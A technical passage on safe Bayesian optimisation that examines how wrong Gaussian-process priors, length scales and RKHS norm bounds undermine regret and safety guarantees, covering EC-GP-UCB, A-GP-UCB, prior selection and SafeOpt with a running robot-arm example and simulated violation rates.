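$$-\frac{1}{1+\rho} - \frac{1}{2}\ln(1-\rho^2) - \ln 2\pi.$$

As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1, the first term changes only from −1 to −½, while the second grows without limit. A longer length scale brings $\rho$ closer to 1, so the best-fitting length scale is infinite.

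In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, Karvonen and Oates (2022) proved that, for Matérn-type kernels, the estimated length scale is infinite when two or more noise-free scores all differ from the prior mean by the same amount. The posterior standard deviation then falls to zero everywhere. They also showed that a common form of cross-validation fails in the same way, and that estimating the prior mean or variance along with the length scale does not help. Their theorem requires exactly constant data. If the scores vary at all, the estimated length scale is finite, although the predictions can be extremely sensitive to small changes in the data.

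If the model assumes some noise, the variance is no longer zero, but the length scale can still be infinite. Suppose the engineer tries the robot arm at gains 1 and 1.2, gets a score of 1 both times, and assumes a noise variance of 0.25 as before. With a squared exponential kernel, the maximum-likelihood length scale is again infinite. The posterior mean is then 0.89 and the standard deviation 0.33 at every gain from 0 to 5. The lower bound with $\beta = 2$ is 0.22, far above the threshold of −1, so the safety test accepts the whole range, including every gain that crashes the arm. Any two scores that average 1 and differ by less than about 0.7 also give an infinite length scale.

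More trials in the same region may not help. *Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Ziomek, Adachi and Osborne, 2024) illustrates this with a function that has a narrow peak at 0.3. When the length scale was fitted by maximum likelihood to five points, the optimiser kept choosing $x = 1$ and missed the peak, which it could find with a suitable length scale. An optimiser could miss a narrow dip into the crash region in the same way, with worse consequences.

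Berkenkamp and colleagues trace the problem to the stationary kernel. Random draws from a Gaussian process with such a kernel vary at a similar rate everywhere, so scores from one small region seem enough to determine the length scale for the whole range. Functions in the kernel's RKHS can vary less uniformly. In one example, they modelled an almost linear function with a single bump, averaging over many plausible length scales instead of picking one. Most of the posterior weight still fell on length scales that were too long, and the two-standard-deviation band did not contain the function.

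Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, take a more cautious approach. With little data, short and long length scales often explain the scores about equally well. They therefore find an interval that contains the true length scale with high probability, and build one band wide enough for every value in it. The band uses the standard deviation for the shortest length scale and replaces the multiplier $\beta$ with

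$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell_{\max}}{\ell_{\min}}}\left(\beta + \frac{2\|\mathbf{y}\|}{\sigma_n}\right)$$

for a single input, where $\beta$ is the largest multiplier needed in the interval and $\|\mathbf{y}\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared scores. The added term allows for disagreement between the posterior means.

For the arm after one score of 1, with $\beta = 2$ and a fourfold range of length scales, the new multiplier is 12. The lower bound at gain 1 is −4.6, and no gain passes the test. Capone and colleagues allow a smaller added term if the means are close. Without any added term, the multiplier is 4 and gain 1 just passes. Their guarantee requires a prior distribution over length scales and a function drawn from a process with one of those length scales, so it does not cover a mostly smooth function with one sharp bump.

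A prior over length scales can also keep a single fitted length scale within a sensible range, as Stenger and colleagues recommend for ordinary tuning. Karvonen and Oates object that this is rather arbitrary, because the chosen prior then determines the estimate. But with so few trials, the engineer has to supply much of the information about untested gains anyway.

### Functions that a longer length scale excludes

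For a frequentist guarantee, the function must lie in the kernel's RKHS and have a norm of at most $B$. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a lemma by Bull which shows that every function in the RKHS for a length scale $\ell$ also lies in the RKHS for any shorter $\ell'$, and that with one input its norm grows by at most a factor of $\sqrt{\ell/\ell'}$. An engineer who shortens the length scale from 0.4 to 0.1 can therefore keep the guarantee by doubling $B$, but this widens the band and slows the search.

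The reverse does not hold for squared exponential kernels. Consider a bump of width $s$, $f(x) = \exp(-x^2/2s^2)$. Up to a constant, its squared RKHS norm is the integral over all frequencies $\omega$ of

$$\frac{|\hat f(\omega)|^2}{\hat k(\omega)},$$

where the hats denote Fourier transforms. The numerator falls in proportion to $e^{-s^2\omega^2}$ and the denominator in proportion to $e^{-\ell^2\omega^2/2}$. The integral is therefore finite only if $\ell < \sqrt{2}\,s$, and in that case

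$$\|f\|_k^2 = \frac{s^2}{\ell\sqrt{2s^2 - \ell^2}}.$$

The RKHS norm of a bump of width 0.1 is 1 at a length scale of 0.1, 1.9 at 0.14, and infinite from about 0.141. An engineer who assumes a length scale of 0.4 therefore excludes this bump, whatever the choice of $B$. Fiedler and colleagues warn that wrong hyperparameters can put the true function outside the RKHS even when the engineer has picked the right type of kernel.

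With a squared exponential kernel, functions in the RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes. This does not extend the guarantee to all continuous functions, because the guarantee needs a fixed $B$ and the norms of the approximations can grow without limit as they get closer.

A wrong length scale is less harmful with a Matérn kernel. Karvonen and Oates explain that the kernel's smoothness setting determines which functions belong to the RKHS, so changing the length scale changes only their norms. With smoothness 5/2, however, a length scale four times too long can still multiply the norm by up to 32.

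### When δ survives a slightly wrong prior

A small error in $B$ weakens the frequentist guarantee gradually. Suppose the engineer assumes $B = 3$, but the true norm is 3.3. The multiplier is then too small by 0.3. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem still applies with the true norm, but it allows a higher failure probability for the multiplier actually used. With $R = 0.5$ and an information gain of at most 2, that probability rises from the intended $\delta$ of 0.01 to 0.09. If the true norm exceeds about 3.7, the theorem provides no guarantee.

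For the Bayesian guarantee, the corresponding question is what happens when the function comes from a different distribution than the assumed prior. Let $Q$ be the assumed distribution of functions and $P$ the true one, with the same noise and the same algorithm under both. Let $A$ be the event that the guarantee fails, so $Q(A) \le \delta$. If $P$ has a density ratio $L = dP/dQ$, then

$$P(A) = \mathbb{E}_Q[L\,\mathbf{1}_A] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_Q[L^2]}\,\sqrt{Q(A)} \le \|L\|_{L^2(Q)}\,\sqrt{\delta}.$$

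Here $\mathbf{1}_A$ is 1 if the guarantee fails and 0 otherwise. The first step reweights the functions from $Q$ to $P$, and the second applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The true failure probability is therefore at most the $L^2$ norm of the density ratio times $\sqrt\delta$.

The square root makes this bound loose. Even with a perfect prior, where the norm is 1, the bound on the failure probability is 10 per cent when $\delta = 0.01$. With a norm of 2, the engineer would have to set $\delta$ to 0.000025 to guarantee a true failure probability of at most 1 per cent from this bound.

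The norm has a simple form if both distributions are normal with mean zero. One can combine the scores at a finite set of inputs into new quantities that are independent under both distributions. If $r_i$ is the true variance of the $i$th quantity divided by its assumed variance, then

$$\|L\|_{L^2(Q)}^2 = \prod_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{r_i(2-r_i)}}$$

as long as every $r_i$ is below 2. Otherwise the norm is infinite.

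With inputs at 0 and 0.1 and an assumed length scale of 0.4, the norm is 1.02 and the bound is useful if the true length scale is 0.35. If the true length scale is 0.1, as in the opening example, the difference between the two scores has 12.8 times its assumed variance and the bound gives no information. With four inputs spaced 0.1 apart, the bound gives no information even when the true length scale is 0.35, because the combination $f(0) - 3f(0.1) + 3f(0.2) - f(0.3)$ has 2.2 times its assumed variance, which makes the norm infinite.

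If the noise model is also wrong, $L$ gains another factor with each trial. If the model assumes normal noise but the true noise is Student's t, the norm is infinite from the first trial.

On a continuous range of inputs, the density ratio may not exist. Suppose the true prior variance is 1.1 and the engineer assumes 1. In the expansion of a random draw given earlier, the squares $z_i^2$ of the infinitely many coefficients average 1 under the assumed prior $Q$ and 1.1 under the true prior $P$. The set of functions with an average of 1 therefore has probability one under $Q$ and zero under $P$. Two distributions separated by such a set are called mutually singular, and no reweighting of $Q$ can produce $P$. On a finite grid of $n$ gains the ratio exists, but its norm is $0.99^{-n/4}$, which is 3.5 for the arm's 501 gains and about 290,000 for a grid ten times as fine.

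Mutually singular priors are common. By the Feldman–Hájek theorem, two Gaussian distributions over functions either each have a density with respect to the other or are mutually singular, and they can have these densities only if their kernels have the same RKHS. Squared exponential kernels with different length scales have different RKHSs, so over a continuous range of inputs their priors are mutually singular, however small the difference in length scale.

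A small error in the prior need not ruin the confidence band. If the true prior variance is 1.1 and the model assumes 1, the assumed standard deviation is about 5 per cent too small. Before any trials, the true score at a given gain then falls outside a band of 4.8 assumed standard deviations roughly five times in a million, about three times as often as the model predicts.

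## Regret bounds that allow for a wrong prior

The standard frequentist theorems give no guarantee if the true function lies outside the assumed RKHS, even by a tiny amount. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, relax this assumption by adding a tolerance. They assume that some function $\tilde f$ satisfies

$$\|\tilde f\|_k \le B \quad\text{and}\quad |f(x)-\tilde f(x)| \le \epsilon \ \text{ at every input } x.$$

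Here $\epsilon$ is a fixed limit on the model's error, separate from the measurement noise. Within this margin the true function $f$ may have any shape, including jumps. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, for example, an engineer who assumes a length scale of 0.4 still allows for a bump of width 0.1 on an otherwise flat function, as long as the bump is at most 0.05 high.

A larger $B$ allows a closer approximation, and so a smaller valid $\epsilon$, but it widens the standard band. An engineer who prefers a small $B$ may therefore need a large $\epsilon$.

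### How EC-GP-UCB widens the band

Bogunovic and Krause's algorithm EC-GP-UCB (for "enlarged confidence") is GP-UCB with a larger multiplier. The derivation compares the real scores with the scores that $\tilde f$ would have produced under the same noise:

1. If the scores had come from $\tilde f$, the usual band with multiplier $\beta_t$ would contain $\tilde f$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
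2. Each real score differs from its imaginary counterpart by at most $\epsilon$.
3. The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the scores, so these differences shift it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shift at input $x$ after $t$ trials is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{t}\,\sigma_t(x)/\sigma_n$.
4. Adding this shift to the band changes the multiplier from $\beta_t$ to $\beta_t + \epsilon\sqrt{t}/\sigma_n$.

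The factor $\sqrt t$ covers the worst case, in which all the errors push a prediction in the same direction. For the robot arm, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\sigma_n = 0.5$, the multiplier rises by 0.5 after 25 trials and by 1.4 after 200. If all the trials are at a single gain, the extra width there stays just below $\epsilon$. If only 25 of 200 trials are at that gain and the rest are far away, the extra width at that gain is about 0.14, nearly three times $\epsilon$. At a gain far from all the trials, $\sigma_t$ stays near 1, and the extra width keeps growing as trials are added elsewhere.

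With probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret of EC-GP-UCB is of order

$$B\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + \gamma_T\sqrt{T} + \epsilon\,T\sqrt{\gamma_T},$$

leaving out the dependence on $\delta$. The first two terms are the usual ones for GP-UCB. The third grows at least in proportion to $T$, so the bound no longer shows that average regret shrinks to zero.

### Regret that no algorithm can remove

No algorithm can avoid regret of order $\epsilon T$ in general. Suppose that the true score is 0 at every gain except one, where it is 0.05. The zero function has norm 0 and is within 0.05 of the true function everywhere, so the assumption holds with $\epsilon = 0.05$. An algorithm that does not know where the spike is has no chance of hitting that exact point in a continuous range, so every trial returns 0, even without noise. Each trial therefore has a regret of 0.05, which adds up to 10 units over 200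 trials.

All of these trials are harmless, but three crashes of the arm, each with a true score of −1.8, would add almost as much regret. The proven regret bound for EC-GP-UCB is much looser. With the constants from Bogunovic and Krause's proof, its third term is at least 120 for 200 trials on the arm, twelve times the unavoidable regret.

EC-GP-UCB also requires $\epsilon$ as an input. If an engineer runs ordinary GP-UCB instead, the proof fails because it requires the uncertainty at the best input to shrink, and GP-UCB may rarely try inputs near it. Bogunovic and Krause therefore propose a second algorithm that does not need $\epsilon$. Like the elimination algorithm that Cai and colleagues analysed, it always tries the most uncertain remaining input, but it discards inputs only at the end of a phase, and each phase is twice as long as the last. With a wrong model it may discard the best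 input, but it always keeps one that is nearly as good. Its regret is of the same order as EC-GP-UCB's, up to logarithmic factors. On the arm, it would also soon try gains at the far end of the range.

*Bayesian Optimization on Networks* (2025) extends the regret analysis for functions outside the RKHS to Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling can also allow for a wrong model by using a fractional posterior, which gives the data less weight.

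### Separate models for separate regions

In May 2026, Maran and Szepesvári (2026), in *Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization*, improved the bound from about $\gamma_T\sqrt T + \sqrt{\gamma_T}\,\epsilon T$ to about $\sqrt{\gamma_T T} + \epsilon T$, up to logarithmic factors. The part due to model error now nearly matches the unavoidable amount. Their algorithm adapts an earlier method that divides the range of inputs into regions:

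1. Fit a separate Gaussian process in each region, using only the trials made there.
2. Compute the upper bounds in every region, and try the input with the highest one overall.
3. When a region of side $\rho$ has collected about $\rho^{-\alpha}$ trials, halve each of its sides and fit a new model in each part.

An error in one region can no longer distort predictions in another. In a region with $N$ trials, the multiplier rises by only $\epsilon\sqrt N/\sigma_n$. If 50 of the arm's 200 trials fall in one region, the increase there is 0.7 instead of 1.4.

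The splitting rule also limits the information gain. In a region of size $\rho$, the kernel's eigenvalues (the weights $\lambda_i$ in the expansion of a random draw) shrink in proportion to $\rho^\alpha$, while the rule allows only about $\rho^{-\alpha}$ trials. These two effects cancel, so the information gain within each region stays small. By the usual GP-UCB argument, misspecification then adds roughly $\epsilon N$ to the regret in a region with $N$ trials, and about $\epsilon T$ across all regions.

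This argument requires the eigenvalues to shrink in this way and the associated functions $\varphi_i$ to stay bounded in every region. Matérn kernels meet both conditions. Some other kernels behave like linear models with about $\gamma_T$ dimensions. Earlier work showed that regret in such models can grow as $\sqrt{\gamma_T}\,\epsilon T$, so the older bound cannot be improved for every kernel. The gain is largest for rough Matérn kernels with many input dimensions, where $\gamma_T$ grows almost as fast as $T$. The new algorithm still requires the value of $\epsilon$.

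### Shrinking the length scale during the run

An engineer who cannot name an $\epsilon$ can instead let the model become rougher over time. Berkenkamp and colleagues do this in A-GP-UCB, an adaptive version of GP-UCB. With $d$ inputs, an initial length scale $\ell_0$ and an initial norm bound $B_0$, the algorithm uses

$$\ell_t = \frac{\ell_0}{g(t)}, \qquad B_t = b(t)\,g(t)^d\,B_0$$

in trial $t$, where $g$ and $b$ slowly increase without limit. Eventually the length scale is short enough and the norm bound high enough to include the true function. Shortening the length scale further does not exclude it again, because $B_t$ rises fast enough to offset the growth in its norm.

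The proof of the regret bound divides the run into two phases. In the first, the model may be too smooth and the confidence band may not contain the function, so the proof bounds the regret of each trial by $2B$, where $B$ is the function's true norm. In the second, the band is valid and the usual GP-UCB argument applies. Total regret still grows more slowly than $T$ if $g$ and $b$ increase slowly enough.

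The first phase can be long. Berkenkamp and colleagues give $g(t) = \ln t$ as one schedule that works in theory. If the initial length scale is four times too long, $g$ has to reach 4, which takes 55 trials. If it is ten times too long, $g$ has to reach 10, which takes about 22,000. The engineer cannot tell when the phase is over without knowing the true length scale. For practical use, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest faster schedules that depend on the trials so far, combined with ordinary length-scale estimation.

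On an almost linear function with a single bump, like the one described earlier, averaging over plausible length scales left the optimiser stuck at a local optimum, while A-GP-UCB found inputs close to the best. The other tests optimised random synthetic functions and the settings of a program that classifies handwritten digits, so a bad trial only wasted computing time. A robot would be at more risk, because the optimiser can rule out a missed narrow peak only by exploring until its trials cover the whole range. On the arm, that range includes the gains between 2 and 5, all of which cause a crash.

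### Choosing among candidate priors

Another approach starts with a list of priors and uses the scores to choose among them. PE-GP-UCB, which Ziomek and co-workers proposed in 2025, computes an upper bound for every input under every prior on the list, then picks the input and prior with the highest bound. If the chosen prior's prediction errors add up to too much over the run, the algorithm removes that prior from the list.

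In *Adaptive Prior Selection in Gaussian Process Bandits with Thompson Sampling*, Sandberg and Chehreghani (2025) found this rule too optimistic, because it favours whichever prior gives the highest upper bound. They studied two alternatives. PE-GP-TS replaces the upper bounds with one random function from each remaining prior's posterior. HP-GP-TS draws a prior according to its current probability of being the true one, then draws a function from that prior's posterior. They proved that the expected regret of HP-GP-TS grows more slowly than $T$, but their bound for PE-GP-TS contains a term for which they could not prove this. Both methods had lower regret than PE-GP-UCB in tests on synthetic and real-world data.

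These guarantees assume that the right prior is on the list and that the function is a random draw from it. PE-GP-TS never removes the last remaining prior, however badly it predicts. It also tests a prior only when that prior is selected, so a very pessimistic prior may stay on the list without ever being tested. Remaining on the list at the end is therefore weak evidence that a prior is right.

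A few similar scores can also raise the probability of the wrong candidate. Suppose the list contains length scales of 0.1 and 0.4 with equal initial probability, and two noise-free trials 0.1 apart both return a score of 1. The probability of the longer length scale rises to 78 per cent. If the true length scale is 0.1, HP-GP-TS will usually choose its next trial using a model that is too smooth.

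Yu, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Large Language Models to Compile Task-Relevant Context into Bayesian Optimisation*, give a regret bound for GP-UCB that does not require a correct prior. They studied language models that write the optimisation program, including its prior, but the bound applies to a wrong prior from any source. It adds at most

$$\Delta_{\max}\sqrt{\bar\kappa/2}$$

to the expected regret per trial. $\Delta_{\max}$ is the largest possible regret of one trial, and $\bar\kappa$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of functions is from the correct one. If $\Delta_{\max}$ is 3 and $\bar\kappa$ is 0.02, the addition is 0.3 per trial, or 60 over 200 trials.

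This term disappears only if new data corrects the model. Yu and colleagues warn that new data may not do so, because an overconfident wrong prior can lead the optimiser to avoid the inputs that would expose the error.

### Does a robust regret bound make the trials safe?

The theorems for EC-GP-UCB, the phased algorithm, region splitting, shrinking length scales, prior selection and miscalibrated models concern only performance and do not involve the safety threshold $h$. Fiedler and colleagues note that the methods of Berkenkamp and colleagues and of Bogunovic and Krause may try unsafe inputs, and so do not solve the problem of safe optimisation.

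Allowing for model error can even make an unconstrained search more dangerous. After one trial on the arm at gain 1, with a score of 1, GP-UCB with $\beta = 2$ picks gain 2.25. EC-GP-UCB moves farther from the one gain that has worked as the engineer allows for more model error, picking 2.30 if $\epsilon = 0.05$ and 2.59 if $\epsilon = 0.5$. All three choices crash the arm, and the modelled chance of a crash rises from 6.7 per cent at gain 2.25 to 10 per cent at gain 2.59.

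The same wider band can protect the arm if the engineer uses its lower edge as a safety test. The band contains $\tilde f$, and the true score may be lower by another $\epsilon$, so the test becomes

$$\mu_t(x) - \left(\beta_t + \frac{\epsilon\sqrt t}{\sigma_n}\right)\sigma_t(x) - \epsilon \ \ge\ h.$$

If $B$, $\epsilon$ and the noise limit are all correct and $\beta_t$ is the theoretical multiplier, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, every input that passes the test is safe in every trial. SafeOpt uses the lower bound in a similar way but makes no allowance for $\epsilon$. With the simpler choice $\beta = 2$, the test without $\epsilon$ accepts gains from about 0.2 to 1.8 after the first trial. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the range shrinks to 0.25 to 1.75. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, even a gain of 1 narrowly fails.

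This protection depends on knowing $\epsilon$, which cannot be determined from safe trials because a narrow dip between two tried gains can leave every score unchanged, as the narrow spike did in the regret example. An algorithm that adapts to an unknown $\epsilon$ runs some poor trials in the process, and any of them could be a crash. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure safety in practice when safety depends on a numerical bound on the RKHS norm. The wider test depends on both such a bound and $\epsilon$.

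Cliffs make the required $\epsilon$ very large. Suppose the true score falls by $J$ between inputs $x$ and $x'$. The inequality that links the norm to roughness limits how much of this fall $\tilde f$ can reproduce, and errors at the two inputs have to make up the rest. Therefore

$$\epsilon \ \ge\ \tfrac12\left(J - B\sqrt{2-2k(x,x')}\right).$$

In another version of the arm example, the score falls from 1 to −1.8 within a tenth of a length scale. If $B = 3$, the smooth function can account for only 0.3 of this 2.8 fall, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 1.25. If the score falls in a sudden jump instead, $\epsilon$ must be at least 1.4, half the fall.

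With $\epsilon = 1.25$, the safety test will in practice never accept a gain with a true score of 1. The lower bound approaches only 1 − 2 × 1.25 = −1.5 however often the engineer repeats the trial, and the threshold is −1. The regret theorems still apply, but over 200 trials their bounds now allow at least 250 units of regret, enough for 83 crashes with a regret of 3 each.

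## Keeping to a safe set: SafeOpt and the violations measured when its assumptions fail

Before each trial, SafeOpt uses the data so far to certify a set of inputs as safe, and it chooses only from that set. Yanan Sui and co-workers introduced it in 2015, and it has many variants. According to the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), the variants all construct the safe set first, then identify the inputs that could enlarge it and those that could have the highest score.

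### One round of SafeOpt

The engineer supplies a kernel, a noise level, a threshold $h$ and a starting set $S_0$ of inputs that are known to be safe. On the robot arm, $S_0$ contains only gain 1. The original version also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper limit on how steeply the score can change. Round $t$ then goes as follows:

1. Compute the confidence band $\mu_{t-1}(x) \pm \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ at every input, and keep only the part that lies inside all the earlier bands. Its edges are $\ell_t(x)$ and $u_t(x)$. For inputs in $S_0$, the lower edge starts at $h$.
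2. Add to the safe set every input that is close enough to a safe one that the score cannot fall below $h$ in between.
3. Find the expanders. These are safe inputs at which a true score as high as $u_t$ would certify at least one new input.
4. Find the maximisers. These are safe inputs whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound in the safe set, so any of them could still be the best.
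5. Run a trial at the expander or maximiser with the widest band, and add the score to the data.

In symbols, the safe set in step 2 is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{x' : \ell_t(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h \ \text{ for some } x \in S_{t-1}\}.$$

Suppose the first trial on the arm, at gain 1, returned a score of 1, and the engineer uses $\beta = 2$ and $L = 4$. The lower bound at gain 1 is −0.09, which is 0.91 above the threshold. With a slope of at most 4, the score can fall that far only if the gain changes by at least about 0.23, so the safe set runs from 0.77 to 1.23. The band is widest at the two ends, so the next trial goes to one of them.

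A Lipschitz constant is hard to choose in practice. Berkenkamp and colleagues removed it for their quadrotor and applied the band directly to untried inputs:

$$S_t = S_0 \cup \{x : \mu_{t-1}(x) - \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x) \ge h\}.$$

On the arm, this test accepted gains from about 0.2 to 1.8 after one trial, so the next trial might be at gain 1.8, close to the point where the arm starts to crash. Extrapolation now depends only on the kernel, so a length scale that is too long directly enlarges the safe set. Finding expanders also takes more work, because for each safe input the program has to refit the model as if a trial there had returned the upper bound, then check whether any new input passes.

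SafeOpt includes expanders because an ordinary selection rule gives no reason to sample the edge of the safe set if scores there look poor, even when a much better region lies just beyond it. Sui and co-workers found that GP-UCB restricted to the safe set explores too little for this reason. SafeOpt spends most of its early trials near the edge and later switches between expanders and maximisers. At the end, the engineer takes the safe input with the highest lower bound.

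### Why a valid band rules out violations

The safety proof is short. Suppose the band contains the true function at every input in every round, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\beta_t$ is large enough. The inputs in $S_0$ are safe by assumption. If SafeOpt adds $x'$ because of a safe input $x$, then

$$f(x') \ \ge\ f(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ \ge\ \ell_t(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ \ge\ h,$$

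so $x'$ is safe too, and the same argument covers every later addition. In the version without $L$, the lower bound at $x'$ is itself at least $h$, and one step is enough. SafeOpt never leaves the safe set, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ there is no violation in the entire run.

This argument does not use steps 3 to 5, so any rule for choosing among the certified inputs is equally safe. Variants that differ only in this rule have the same guarantee and fail under the same conditions. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, which extends the proof to several safety functions at once, points out that the function need not be random. An adversary could choose it, as long as its RKHS norm is at most $B$.

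The guarantee concerns the true score $f(x)$, the average over repeated runs. If the noise comes from the sensors, this is what the engineer wants. But the noise may come from the arm itself, which swings a little differently each time. In that case, at a gain with a true score of −0.8 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, 34 per cent of runs score below −1. Stenger and colleagues define the safe optimisation problem more strictly, applying the limit to the noisy result of each trial.

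SafeOpt also has a performance guarantee, but only for the inputs it can reach from $S_0$ through safe ones. If the best gains lie beyond a dangerous stretch, it will not find them. Within the reachable part, it comes within $\epsilon$ of the best score after a number of trials $n$ that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n} \ \ge\ \frac{C\,(N+1)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance the engineer accepts, $N$ is the number of reachable inputs and $C$ is the constant from the GP-UCB bound. For the arm, with 200 reachable gains, $B = 3$ and a tolerance of 0.2, this takes more than a million trials. The safety guarantee applies from the first trial.

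The original version of SafeOpt keeps only the overlap of all the bands, so its safe set never shrinks. If the model is wrong and SafeOpt certifies a gain by mistake, that gain remains certified even after it has crashed the arm. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* therefore also gives a practical version that recomputes the safe set from the current band alone. An empty overlap at some input is a useful warning, since it means that at least one of the bands missed the true score there and that an assumption is false.

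### A multiplier that the engineer can compute

The proof needs a multiplier that makes the band valid. Chowdhury and Gopalan's version contains the maximum information gain, which is awkward to calculate. It also requires the model to assume a noise variance of at least 1, four times the variance in the arm example. Fiedler and colleagues instead use a result from a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

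$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(\mathbf{I} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\mathbf{K}_t\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

The first term, $B$, is the upper bound on the RKHS norm. It covers the engineer's uncertainty about the shape of the function and would be needed even if the measurements had no noise. The second term covers noise. $R$ bounds the size of the real noise and $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the model, so $R/\sqrt\lambda$ is 1 when the noise is normally distributed and that variance is correct.

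The log-determinant is twice the information the trials have supplied. The program can calculate it from the inputs tried so far, without searching for the most informative placement. The last part depends on the failure probability $\delta$: it equals 9.2 for $\delta = 0.01$ and only doubles if the engineer lowers $\delta$ to 0.0001.

For the arm after one trial, the log-determinant is ln 5, or 1.6. With $\delta = 0.01$, the noise term is $\sqrt{1.6 + 9.2}$, or 3.3, and an engineer who assumes $B = 3$ gets a multiplier of 6.3. The lower bound at gain 1 is −2.0, so without a Lipschitz constant SafeOpt certifies no new gains and can only repeat the starting one. If every trial at that gain returns a score of 1, SafeOpt certifies gains from about 0.9 to 1.1 after the third trial. After ten trials the range is about 0.74 to 1.26, still much narrower than the range after a single trial with $\beta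 = 2$.

### Fixed multipliers in practice

As far as Fiedler and colleagues could establish, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt replaced the theoretical multiplier with a rule of thumb. The quadrotor researchers used $\beta = 2$, and other groups have used 3 or 4. Researchers do this because the theoretical bands are often so wide that the search cannot start, as on the arm, and because the formula requires a value of $B$ that nobody knows.

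These round numbers have a clear meaning only if the function is a random draw from the prior. Under that assumption, an input exactly at the edge of the safe set has a 2.3 per cent chance of being unsafe with $\beta = 2$, 0.13 per cent with $\beta = 3$ and 0.003 per cent with $\beta = 4$. If an engineer runs 25 trials, all at the edge and with independent risks, the chance of at least one violation is 44 per cent with $\beta = 2$, 3.3 per cent with $\beta = 3$ and 0.08 per cent with $\beta = 4$. Most trials are not right at the edge, so real risks under a correct prior would be lower, but $\beta = 2$ clearly gives weak protection over a long run.

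For a fixed function of limited norm, the formula does not support $\beta = 2$ or $\beta = 3$ for any value of $B$. If the noise level is right and $\delta = 0.01$, the noise term alone is at least 3.03 before the first trial. After one trial on the arm, $\beta = 4$ allows $B$ to be at most 0.7, but the arm's true score has a norm of at least 2.3.

### Why engineers cannot derive $B$

Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the many mathematical expressions for the RKHS norm in search of one that an engineer could use. Some formulas build the norm from the function's values at finitely many inputs, but they need exact values and in general give only lower bounds on the norm. Others, such as the frequency integral used earlier for the narrow bump, explain well what the norm penalises, but an engineer would have to know the function already to evaluate them. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization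 and its ramifications for control*, it is usually harmless to assume that the function lies in the RKHS, but difficult to put a numerical bound on its norm.

Engineers do often know roughly how high a score can get and how fast it can change. Neither fact limits the norm from above. Consider adding a small ripple to the arm's score,

$$r(x) = 0.01\cos\left(\frac{2\pi (x-c)}{1.5}\right) e^{-(x-c)^2/2},$$

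where $c$ is a gain in the middle of the range. With a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1, the squared norm of a ripple of height $a$ and frequency $\omega$ with this envelope is $a^2\cosh(\omega^2)$. The ripple is 0.01 high, its slope stays below 0.05, and it would be practically impossible to detect among noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its norm is 46. If the crests were 1 apart instead of 1.5, the norm would be 2.6 million.

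Such a ripple would hardly affect whether the arm crashes, and a small model-error tolerance like the one Bogunovic and Krause use would cover it. But a SafeOpt guarantee with $B = 3$ no longer applies to the arm with the ripple. Because the norm is sensitive to details that do not matter for safety, it is hard to intuit a reasonable value.

Choosing a very large $B$ to be safe does not solve the problem either. Fiedler and colleagues note that the search then gets stuck and that engineers cannot tell what counts as very large. Researchers have tried to estimate $B$ from data or to replace it with a limit on the function's slope.

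### How often SafeOpt failed in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues measured what happens when the multiplier is too small but the model has the correct kernel, length scale and noise variance. They generated random functions on the interval from 0 to 1 using a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14, and scaled each one to an RKHS norm of exactly 10.

They first tested the band without any optimisation. For each of 100 functions, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy scores at random inputs and checked whether the band with $\beta = 2$ contained the whole function. It failed on an average of 2,727 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions. That is close to the largest standard deviation possible with that average, so the band must have failed nearly every time on some functions and hardly ever on others.

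A band's failure need not cause a violation, because it may occur at an input that SafeOpt never tries or consist of the band being too low. The researchers therefore also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions. They set the safety threshold a little below each function's average, which made part of the range unsafe, and supplied a Lipschitz constant about 10 per cent larger than necessary. The table gives final performance, which is the true score at the input that looked best at the end, as a percentage of the distance from the threshold to the best possible score.

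| Multiplier | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Formula, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Formula, $B = 10$ (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Formula, $B = 20$ (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |

With the correct norm, there were no violations in a million runs, although $\delta = 0.01$ would have allowed up to 10,000. The theoretical band is evidently much wider than these functions required. The multiplier is always larger than $B$, so with $B = 10$ the band is more than five times as wide as with $\beta = 2$. This explains why almost a third of the runs never started. Doubling $B$ as a precaution could not reduce violations any further, and it stopped more than two thirds of the runs.

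The row for $B = 2.5$ shows why the worst function matters more than the average. The average violation rate was 0.859 per cent, below the permitted 1 per cent, but the rate on the worst function was 13 times the permitted rate. A researcher who looked only at averages might wrongly conclude that the guarantee held despite a fourfold error in the norm.

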